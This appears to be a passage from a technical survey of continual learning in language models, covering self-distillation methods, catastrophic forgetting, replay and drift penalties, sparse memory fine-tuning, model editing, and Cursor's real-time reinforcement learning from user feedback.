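$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

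Suppose that after "Halden repairs the K40 in" the student gives "Leeds" a probability of 70 per cent, "Rotterdam" 1 per cent and everything else 29 per cent, while the teacher gives them 5, 90 and 5 per cent. The divergence is $0.9\ln 90 + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.7) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.29)$, or about 3.8 nats. At "repairs" or "the", where the demonstration makes no difference, it is close to zero, so almost all of the update comes from the one token that contains the new fact. Fine-tuning on a fixed sentence trains the model on every token, including wording that doesn't matter.

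Shenfeld's team derived the method with student and teacher swapped, $D(P\,\|\,T)$, but found that the order above worked better in practice.

Training on the student's own answers matters because a deployed model always continues its own text, including its mistakes. A model trained only on expert sentences has no practice at continuing after it has written "Leeds", so one error can lead to others. SDFT provides the teacher's probabilities at the positions that follow such errors. To test whether using the student's own answers made a difference, the researchers instead trained the student on a fixed set of answers written by the same teacher. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than SDFT.

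The teacher has to perform well and stay close to the original model. The researchers tested both on a task where the model must turn a user's request into a correct call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 42 per cent of requests without a demonstration in its prompt and 100 per cent with one. Each demonstration was a response to that same request, so this shows that the model can use an answer, but not whether it could have found one. An ordinarily fine-tuned model diverged from the original by 1.26 nats, and the prompted teacher by 0.68. The lower figure is for the teacher, not the student that SDFT eventually produces, but it means that there is a target that solves the task without moving as far from the original.

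The researchers then trained the model on three skills separately and compared its percentage scores. The last two columns show its average score on six tests of general ability, on which the original model averaged 65.5%.

| Skill | Untouched | Fine-tuned | SDFT | General ability, fine-tuned | General ability, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
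| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Some individual losses were much larger than the averages. Ordinary fine-tuning on science questions cut the model's score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 35.3, while SDFT cut it to 66.8. When one model learned all three skills in sequence through ordinary fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill as soon as training on the next began. With SDFT, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones.

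On the disaster articles, SDFT gave fully correct answers to 89 per cent of questions and scored 98 per cent on the indirect ones, nearly matching the 91 and 100 per cent the model achieved with the right article in its prompt. SDFT reached these scores only when the teacher's prompt contained both the article and the worked answer. Fully correct answers fell to 75 per cent with only the article, and fell further with only the worked answer.

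SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from its prompt. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on science questions, SDFT gave worse results for a model with 3 billion weights, but scored four points higher for the 7-billion version and seven points higher for the 14-billion version. The student models sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, so the researchers left the first few tokens out of the loss to suppress this. The researchers used expert demonstrations throughout and left learning from user conversations to future work.

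### Learning from written feedback

Often nobody has a good answer to show, but somebody can point out what was wrong. SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, puts that comment into the teacher's prompt in place of the demonstration. In their example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this in its prompt, the same model goes over the code again and its probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range. The program turns the change into a score for each token:

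$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback. A token that becomes less likely once the model has read $f$ gets a negative score, and training discourages it. GRPO, the usual form of reinforcement learning, gives every token in an attempt the same score, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from GRPO, but with SDPO it can still learn from the error messages.

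On 131 recent programming-contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent. GRPO reached 41.2 per cent, which SDPO matched with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when its scores were averaged over each attempt, giving every token the same value, so the written feedback helps by itself and scoring individual tokens helps further. In a shorter run, the model scored 39.9 per cent with error messages alone and 48.3 when the feedback also included a correct solution it had found in another attempt. Adding the failed attempt itself to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5, because the teacher tended to repeat the mistake. As with SDFT, small models gained less, and one with 1.5 billion weights did worse than with GRPO.

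Users type corrections very similar to "Don't include n" every day, so a provider could apply SDPO to them. In the programming experiments, however, the feedback came from running the code, whereas users can be mistaken and some will lie.

### When the teacher knows too much

Hübotter and colleagues listed shorter answers as a benefit of SDPO. When trained with SDPO, Olmo3-7B wrote answers to chemistry questions that were one-eleventh as long as after GRPO, and got more of them right. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Answers also got shorter, but accuracy fell.

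Training with SDPO, with full solutions given to the teacher, cut the score on AIME, a 2024 American mathematics contest, by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. The researchers traced the drop to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". On 100 fairly hard problems, a reasoning model solved 30 per cent unaided, using about 13,000 tokens and 182 such words per answer. With the full solution in its prompt, it solved 98 per cent, using 1,900 tokens and nine such words. A teacher that is given the solution writes with little doubt, and a student trained to imitate it stops checking its work. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its AIME score fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent after training on the answers written unaided, and to 20.2 per cent after training on those written with the solution in the prompt. They suggest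 that confident, compressed reasoning is enough when the test questions resemble the training questions, as in chemistry, but that unfamiliar problems require expressions of doubt.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in five models that reason at length before answering. Their scores on contest mathematics fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The largest loss was in a small model, which fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent, a relative drop of 17 per cent. Training that model with a larger teacher raised its score to 39.2 per cent when the teacher did not have the solution, but lowered it to 35.0 per cent when the solution was in the teacher's prompt. So the harm comes from the extra information. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the whole solution.

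The damage also depended on how long the models could reason. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did at least as well as before training. With 32,000 or more, the extra tokens no longer helped them. Kaur's team counted "forks", positions where even the most likely next token has a probability below 25 per cent. Including the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the median share of forks from 8.3 to 3.5 per cent, so the student was trained towards a teacher that rarely spread its probability across many possible next tokens.

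Turning off Qwen3-4B's long reasoning during training and turning it back on afterwards avoided nearly all of the loss. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), from an overlapping team, reports the same pattern for SDFT, with losses of 8 to 11 points when the reasoning stayed on. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues had used SDFT to raise a reasoning model's medical accuracy from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent. Their demonstrations contained answers without the reasoning, and the test questions resembled the training questions. Both conditions should limit the harm if Kim's and Kaur's explanations are right.

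### Drift over several skills

Shenfeld's experiment with a sequence of three skills suggested that self-distillation prevents forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite for SDPO, a self-distillation method, in training that covered mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4 per cent on mathematics, against 44.7 for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, close to the original model's 32.7, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, down from the original model's 48.9. A version whose teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each step fell to nearly zero after the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

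Part of the problem is a feedback loop, in which the student copies the teacher's quirks and the teacher then absorbs them from the student. Updating the teacher only once every ten steps raised the average score on five tests, after mathematics training, from 65.3 to 71.8 per cent. Another fix, applying only the strongest part of the weight change at half strength, recovered much of the loss on logic puzzles but gave up some of the gain in mathematics.

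Wang's team also proved a result about how far the student drifts. Let $P_0$ be the original model and $P_B$ a student that matches its teacher perfectly. Of all models that succeed as often as $P_B$, let $Q$ be the one closest to $P_0$. With $b$ and $q$ for the next-token probabilities of $P_B$ and $Q$ after the text $h_t$, they showed that

$$D(P_B\,\|\,P_0)-D(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_B}\sum_t D\big(b(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\ \ge 0$$

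The teacher thus pulls the student further from the original than the task requires, unless the two agree at every token. The extra drift builds up wherever the teacher uses only one of several phrasings or methods that would work. The theorem is about drift, and the evidence linking drift to forgetting is separate.

A second theoretical paper, Uemura and Suzuki's *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. They model reasoning as a walk through a graph in which a few steps are hard and most are trivial. They prove that self-distillation changes only the weights for steps the hint mentions, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights along the whole path and can overwrite earlier tasks. The two methods learn a single task about equally well. But in their model each step has its own weights, which is far from true of a language model, and the hint names only the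 hard steps. Their result fits Kaur's finding that brief hints do less harm than full solutions, and it doesn't contradict the failures with teachers that give more help.

*iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the teacher can pull the student at each token. Its target is the distribution closest to the student that still carries a set share of the teacher's information. In the Halden example, a share of one quarter would set the target for "Rotterdam" at about 48 per cent, where SDFT would aim for 90. A small extra penalty keeps the student near a frozen copy of the original model. Across four models and two skills, iSDFT beat SDFT in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. On general tests, 73 per cent of its scores were no more than half a point below the original model's, against 52 per cent for the best competing method.

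iSDFT also improved contest mathematics, but the tests limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which is where Kaur and colleagues had found self-distillation harmless or helpful. The share rises from a quarter to the whole over the first 150 training steps, after which the target is the full teacher again and only the penalty remains. That may be why it did so little for forgetting. When a small model learned tool use and then science, iSDFT lost 2.0 points on tool use and SDFT lost 2.1.

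## Adding knowledge without losing earlier knowledge

In the self-distillation experiments, a model goes through two to four stages of training. A model that learns from its users would go through hundreds, and each stage changes weights that earlier knowledge depends on. Some remedies preserve the model's old answers while it learns. Others try to limit each new lesson's changes to weights that earlier lessons rarely use.

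### Why updates interfere

Inside a network, a fact works a little like an entry in a phone book. The question produces a list of numbers, the key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns the key into another list, from which the model reads the answer. Suppose the model learns a new fact with key $k_b$, and $\delta_b$ is the direction in which its output is wrong. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix, and with it the output for an older fact whose key is $k_a$:

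$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\delta_b k_b^\top \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{change for the old fact}=-\eta\,(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b$$

If all keys have length one, the product in brackets is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the product is 0.3 for the questions about where Halden repairs the K60 pump and the K40. A step that moves the K40 answer towards Rotterdam then moves the K60 answer three-tenths as far.

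*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tracks this effect in models trained on invented biographies. One group of people had home towns and employers drawn from one list, and a second group had theirs drawn from another. The researchers then trained the models on new people whose home towns and employers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed before the models had learned the new people. It partly recovered as they learned them, even though the first group never reappeared in the training data, and then declined slowly.

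The questions share their wording, so their keys overlap. The errors on the new people all pushed the model towards the second list, so every old answer shifted the same way at once. Subtracting the average shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from small changes specific to each fact. The shift partly reversed because the network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length. After rescaling, a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. The new facts eventually need that part too, so training partly undoes the shift.

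The training objective is a second cause. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that gives a share $\beta$ of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the old share adds this to the loss:

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

When a model gives a share $s$ of its probability to an old behaviour and the rest to a new one, the old share adds $-\ln(1-s)$ to the loss on data that show only the new behaviour. The added loss is 0.69 nats when $s$ is a half, 0.11 when it is a tenth, and zero only when the old behaviour is gone. Training on the new data alone therefore drives $s$ to zero, however well the model knew the old behaviour. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data is old, the best value of $s$ is $\lambda$. In a real language model, old and new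 answers mostly belong to different questions and don't compete this directly, but the objective still doesn't reward keeping what the new data leave out.

### Replay and drift penalties

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. A drift penalty instead punishes the model when its predictions on old text move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. With $\pi_0$ for the frozen copy and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the loss becomes

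$$L = L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, measured on the old text, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty.

Operators often can't use the old text, because the pretraining data are enormous or belong to someone else. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own. Given only the marker that starts a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced plausible documents, including Python code and a history of the Cinderella story. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on science and general-knowledge tests, and the penalty on self-written text removed almost all of that drop. Plain replay of documents from another model's training set caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model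 then had to learn those documents as well.

In the same study, a model with 205 million weights learned mathematics from 10 million tokens of text. A LoRA adapter learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, so training fewer weights does not by itself prevent forgetting.

Replay also cannot overcome a language model's storage limit of roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, whatever settings are used. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, which nearly filled it, and it could then improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish and kept its English. Developers now train some small models, designed to be cheap to run, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. If the result holds for these models, the cheapest models to run may be among the worst at continual learning.

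*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that replay significantly reduced forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026) saves computation by replaying old data only when the model's loss on them has risen above the pretrained model's. The method detects forgetting only when it raises the loss on the replay data. If the replay set contains no harmful requests, the model could stop refusing them without triggering any replay. Replaying customers' conversations requires the provider to keep them and train on them repeatedly, which makes the model more likely to reproduce them.

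Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, is an older kind of penalty that acts on the weights instead of the predictions. It estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones more heavily. It needs no old text during later training, but it relies on that estimate, which describes the model as it was when the estimate was made.

### Keeping successive adapters apart

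If overlap causes interference, an operator could try to remove the overlap. O-LoRA, short for orthogonal LoRA, trains a new adapter for each task and penalises any similarity between the input features that the new adapter reacts to and those of earlier adapters. With $A_i$ for the matrix through which adapter $i$ reads its input, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i<t}\|A_iA_t^\top\|^2$$

The overlap between a new adapter and earlier ones is zero when every feature of the new adapter is perpendicular to every earlier feature. Old answers can still change, because the new adapter can react to parts of an old question's key that the old adapter did not use. The key has thousands of numbers, and the old adapter used perhaps 16 combinations of them.

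### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, changed the model's architecture so that each lesson touches only a few weights. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights outside the memory and replaced one block in the twelfth of its 22 layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. Learning works as follows:

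1. **Reading.** For each token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four parallel searches, and mixes their values into its output.
2. **Counting.** The program counts how often a batch of training text reads each slot.
3. **Ranking.** It ranks the slots by how heavily this batch uses them compared with ordinary text.
4. **Training.** It changes the values of the top 500 slots only. The other slots still contribute to the output, but they stay frozen, as does the rest of the model.

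The ranking borrows a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which finds words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere. If the batch reads slot $i$ a total of $c(i)$ times, and the slot appears in $n_i$ of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, its score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{1000+1}{n_i+1}$$

A slot that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the batch's reads and appears in 10 of the ordinary batches scores 0.0045. A slot with four times as many reads that appears in 990 ordinary batches scores 0.00004. The program trains the first slot. The second probably helps with grammar or some other general purpose, and training it would disturb everything else the model does.

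The researchers taught the model 1,000 quiz facts in sequence, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Its score on NaturalQuestions, an unrelated set of questions, then fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA, and 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. The model forgot more when the researchers trained the same number of slots but chose them by raw counts alone, and the gap widened when they trained only 50 slots.

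The method needs a memory layer, which most existing models lack. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 chatbot answers, then trained the model on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions. The last column below, perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

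| Method | Medical exam (%) | Unrelated quiz (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

With a modified ranking rule, sparse memory preserved nearly all earlier knowledge but learned about half as much as LoRA. With the original TF-IDF rule, the medical score rose only to 34.6 unless training could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the output. Lin and colleagues had replaced an existing block before pretraining, but doing so in the finished model damaged it badly. Gupta and colleagues call the study work in progress. It covers one very small model and one subject, and it does not test learning several lessons in sequence.

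### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, tested teaching a model facts one at a time. The facts were invented, so the model could not already know them. One describes a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, O'Neill trained a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-4B for 192 steps and merged it into the weights before starting the next. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Before this training, the model answered 1 to 7 per cent correctly, depending on the type of question, and 75 to 99 per cent with the fact in its prompt.

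One version of the training repeated the bare statement. The other used varied examples, like the generated lines about the Halden pump, plus contrasts with what the model would normally assume. After twenty facts, accuracy on the earlier ones was 1 per cent with repeated statements and 46 per cent with varied examples. Repetition did teach the facts, since the model answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly before it was trained on any later facts. The number of steps was not the main problem, since accuracy with repeated statements was still 6 per cent with only 24 steps per fact.

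O'Neill found that a model's retention of earlier facts depended on how it learned later ones, while how it had learned the earlier facts made no detectable difference. The experiment stored 24 facts by repeated statements and by varied examples, then taught ten more by each method. It counted only questions that the model had answered correctly after both kinds of storage. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model kept 9.0 per cent of what it had learned by repetition and 7.8 per cent of what it had learned from varied examples. When the later facts came as varied examples, it kept 47.8 and 44.2 per cent.

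Even if a provider carefully trains a shared model on one customer's fact, whether the model retains that fact depends on how the provider trains it on the next customer's.

Even the better method damaged the model. After twenty facts taught with varied examples, its average score on general benchmarks had fallen from 81 to 62 per cent. O'Neill tried several remedies:

- **Orthogonal adapters.** O-LoRA did not help. A related method, which removed from each weight update the part predicted to harm earlier facts, improved retention by 1.4 points, no better than removing a random direction.
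- **A drift penalty.** Added to repeated-statement training, it raised retention from 1 to 36 per cent and cut the loss of general ability from 66 points to 5. The model learned each fact less well, however, answering 49 per cent of questions just after training.
- **Periodic consolidation.** Every twenty facts, the program taught all the facts so far to a fresh copy of the original model. General ability recovered each time, but retention didn't improve.

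### Why self-distillation lost here

Shenfeld and colleagues found that their self-distillation method, SDFT, taught a model new facts better than direct training on questions and answers did. In the twenty-fact experiment, however, direct training on varied examples did best. It kept 46 per cent, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for distillation on the student's own answers and 14 per cent for distillation on fixed answers from the teacher.

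The two results conflict less than they seem to. Immediately after the model was taught a single fact, distillation on the student's own answers also scored higher in O'Neill's experiments, at 77 to 78 per cent against 71 to 72 per cent for varied examples. It fell behind only as facts accumulated. Shenfeld and colleagues taught all their facts in one batch, and the only things they taught in sequence were three broad skills.

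The choice of teacher explains much of the difference. In the twenty-fact sequence, the teacher for each new fact was the current model with that fact in its prompt, so it carried the damage from every previous round. By the end, 35 to 46 per cent of the distilled models' outputs ran in loops. When O'Neill repeated the sequence with a teacher frozen at the original model, retention rose from 21 to 54 per cent, and general ability finished 2 points above its starting level instead of 31 below. The best result for direct training in those experiments was similar retention, at 53 per cent, but general ability fell 16 points. SDFT's teacher also changes during training, but three stages may have been too few for the errors to build up.

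Other studies disagree about how well the method teaches facts. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SDFT preserved general ability best on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, but only because it had barely learned the new facts, scoring below 11 per cent. The student's answers were so poor that the teacher had little to correct. If a student asked about the K40 writes a paragraph about garden pumps, the teacher never reaches a position where "Rotterdam" would be the next word. *MixSD* (2026), which trains on text close to what the model would write itself, reports near-perfect learning while keeping up to 100 per cent of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning kept as little as 1 per cent. These results strongly support staying close to the original model, but SDFT's usefulness for teaching isolated facts depends on whether the student can already produce a sensible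 attempt.

### Forgotten facts remain in the weights

When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, O'Neill checked whether the fact was gone by comparing the log-probabilities that the model gave to the original statement $s$ before learning it, just after, and at the end of the sequence.

$$R=\frac{\log p_{\text{end}}(s)-\log p_{\text{before}}(s)}{\log p_{\text{after}}(s)-\log p_{\text{before}}(s)}$$

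If learning raised a fact's log-probability from −60 to −10 and it later fell to −25.5, the fact kept 69 per cent of its gain, so $R$ is 0.69. This was the median $R$ for forgotten facts after repeated-statement training. Statements the model had never learned also became more likely during the sequence, and correcting for this general effect lowers the figure to 57 per cent. No forgotten fact had returned to its starting log-probability.

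When the model answered questions about forgotten facts incorrectly, it often mixed in facts it had learned later. Of 327 such wrong answers, 225 contained material from a later fact. Putting the original statement back in the prompt restored accuracy to 77 per cent in the model trained on varied examples, but this would also work for a fact the model had never learned, so it doesn't show that the model had retained the old one.

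Even before the model forgot anything, it had limited access to what it had learned. It could answer questions that required combining two learned facts only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when both facts were in its prompt. When asked to state a fact that it could answer questions about, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time.

Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts about invented people or real products, and its recall of older facts collapsed. They then took the total change in each weight matrix and subtracted its single strongest direction. This restored most of the old facts, which were still present in the weights, but lowered recall of the new ones. Subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing. Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered on its own only when the new facts were about invented people, whose names were unrelated to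 the answers. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift in the weights kept helping the model with the new facts, and training never reversed it.

Forgetting gives little protection to the chemist whose manufacturing route entered the shared weights. The model may stop giving the route in answer to ordinary questions but still assign its text a far higher probability than it did before she typed it. O'Neill measured this probability but did not try to extract the facts, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could.

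### How long a sequence has worked

Model editing has been tested on far longer sequences. It computes a weight change directly for each batch of short facts instead of using many training steps. Early editors broke down quickly. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the widely used editor MEMIT scored zero on everything after about 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B. The editors that keep working maintain a running average of the error signals from all edits so far and subtract it from each new signal. This removes whatever the edits have in common, which is much like the shared shift that hid old facts in the biography experiments, and makes successive updates nearly perpendicular. Without this step, the model learned nothing from 20,000 edits.

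*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance up to 2 million edits, but did not test the edited models' general abilities at that length. Ma and colleagues tested general abilities on five language-understanding tasks and found little change, but only up to 30,000 edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) went up to 15,000 edits. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) has room for fewer facts because it limits how far each weight can move, so that the file a developer ships never changes. Four updates of 500 facts each used up its capacity quickly, and the paper estimates that twelve would use 90 per cent of it.

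| Study | What the model learned in sequence | Length | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Skills, by self-distillation | 3 skills | Kept all three |
| *In-Cell Learning* | Batches of 500 facts | 4 batches | First batch kept 31% of its recall |
| O'Neill | Single facts, from varied examples | 100 facts | 25–28% accuracy on earlier facts |
| Lin and colleagues | Single facts, in sparse memory | 1,000 facts | 11% loss on unrelated questions |
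| *MEMOIR* | Edited facts | 15,000 edits | 87% recalled, 78% when rephrased |
| Ma and colleagues | Edited facts, 100 at a time | 500,000 edits | Llama-3-8B scored 72% on recall, 67% when rephrased |

The rows measure different things, and the unedited Llama-3-8B already scored 25 per cent on the last test's recall questions. All the long sequences consist of short facts with one known answer. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), which tested editing on real changes to Wikipedia, looking facts up in an external store did far better than any of the editors. Simple LoRA training, with each adapter merged into the weights, also beat the specialised editors, although the study predates the most durable ones.

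The sequences described so far for skills and habits, which text stores handle less well, have three or four stages at most. A model updated every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported, would pass a hundred updates in three weeks.

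## Training on users' behaviour in a live product

The experiments on long sequences of updates used data researchers had prepared in advance. A live product produces new data all day, because users react to nearly every answer and the provider can record what they do. Cursor, which makes the coding model Composer, has described in unusual detail how it trains on those reactions. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and on 30 November its app became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor published its accounts of Composer's training before the name changed.

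### What counts as feedback

Some feedback is deliberate, such as pressing the thumbs-up button, but much more comes from what users do after the model responds. If a programmer accepts Composer's change to a file and the new code is still there later, that counts as approval. A reply such as "No, that broke the login page" counts against the answer and also contains a correction.

Deliberate feedback can be very scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. By contrast, Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change as they type, handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or ignore every suggestion it shows. Both signals are only proxies for whether the model did its job well.

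| Signal | Product | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | ChatGPT | Whether a pleasing answer was also right |
| Heart on a message | Meta AI | Useful answers that nobody feels warmly about |
| Suggestion accepted | Cursor Tab | Whether the code worked |
| Edit still in the codebase later | Composer | Edits the model should have made and didn't |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Composer | Users who gave up without complaining |

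### Turning reactions into rewards

To train on a reaction, the provider has to convert it into a number, the reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Cursor could then give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

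$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of -0.15, so training teaches the model not to make the second suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab goes on to propose changes elsewhere in the code.

The version of Tab trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that rise is relative, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before but have fewer to dismiss. For example, programmers who used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions would now see 790, accept about 303 and dismiss about 487, which is 30 per cent fewer than before.

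### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer has a harder job than Tab, because it runs commands and edits whole files at a user's request. Its developers first train it on simulated coding tasks, where it is easy to imitate a computer but hard to imitate the person giving the instructions. Live training uses the real person. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

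1. Cursor's app records how people respond to the current version, and the company's servers turn billions of tokens of these sessions into rewards.
2. A training program works out from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the change.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become clearly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and starts collecting again.

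The whole cycle takes about five hours. Part of the engineering work is moving the new weights to the servers. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks said that a full copy of the model is about a terabyte, but one training step changes only some of the weights. Sending only the changes can cut the transfer to a twentieth of the full size, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to load them.

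Cursor tested Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor published these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The largest improvement is in speed, which is weak evidence that the code got better. Cursor has since released two newer versions of Composer, so the figures describe an old model.

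At this pace Composer can go through far more rounds of training than any of the experiments on skills, but it is weak evidence that models can avoid forgetting, because each round practises the same job. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the interview that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and wants to free the weights from "distractions". Cursor would lose nothing if Composer forgot its French history, and its tests would probably not detect the loss, whereas a general chatbot needs to keep such knowledge.

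### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor hurries because of the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be the situation, meaning the user's code and request, $a$ the model's action, $R$ the reward, and $J$ the average reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the change to the weights $\theta$ that raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

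In words, training should make each action more or less likely in proportion to its reward, averaged over the actions the model takes with its current weights. The subscript $a\sim\pi_\theta$ expresses this last condition, which actions collected before an update no longer meet once the weights change.

Suppose an old version of a coding model put long comments in half its answers, and users disliked them. After a few updates, the new version does this in 2 per cent of answers. Training again on the old log, where half the answers still have long comments, would keep pushing against a habit that has almost gone, perhaps until the model leaves out comments that people want. The log also contains no reactions to what the model does now. Cursor therefore trains Composer almost entirely on data from the version in use. Tab's cycle was even shorter, at 1.5 to 2 hours. Relying on fresh data leaves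 the training processors idle while users generate the next batch.

### How little each interaction teaches

Rewards from real users are noisy. A programmer may complain because the answer was bad, because the task was nearly impossible, or because they changed their mind. In simulated training, developers can separate these causes by having the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and comparing the attempts, as GRPO does. A live user makes a request once and gets one answer, so if it fails, developers can't tell whether another answer would have done better.

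As a rough calculation, suppose 10 per cent of answers draw a complaint (an invented figure) and an update lowers this by 3.13 per cent, to 9.69 per cent. To distinguish that drop from chance with reasonable confidence, Cursor would need over 70,000 answers from each version. Any plausible complaint rate would require a large sample, and finding the right change to the weights is harder than confirming that one helped. This is why Cursor takes billions of tokens for each update, and why Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient". The method also works only on a model that is already good, because people stop using a bad one and then give no feedback.

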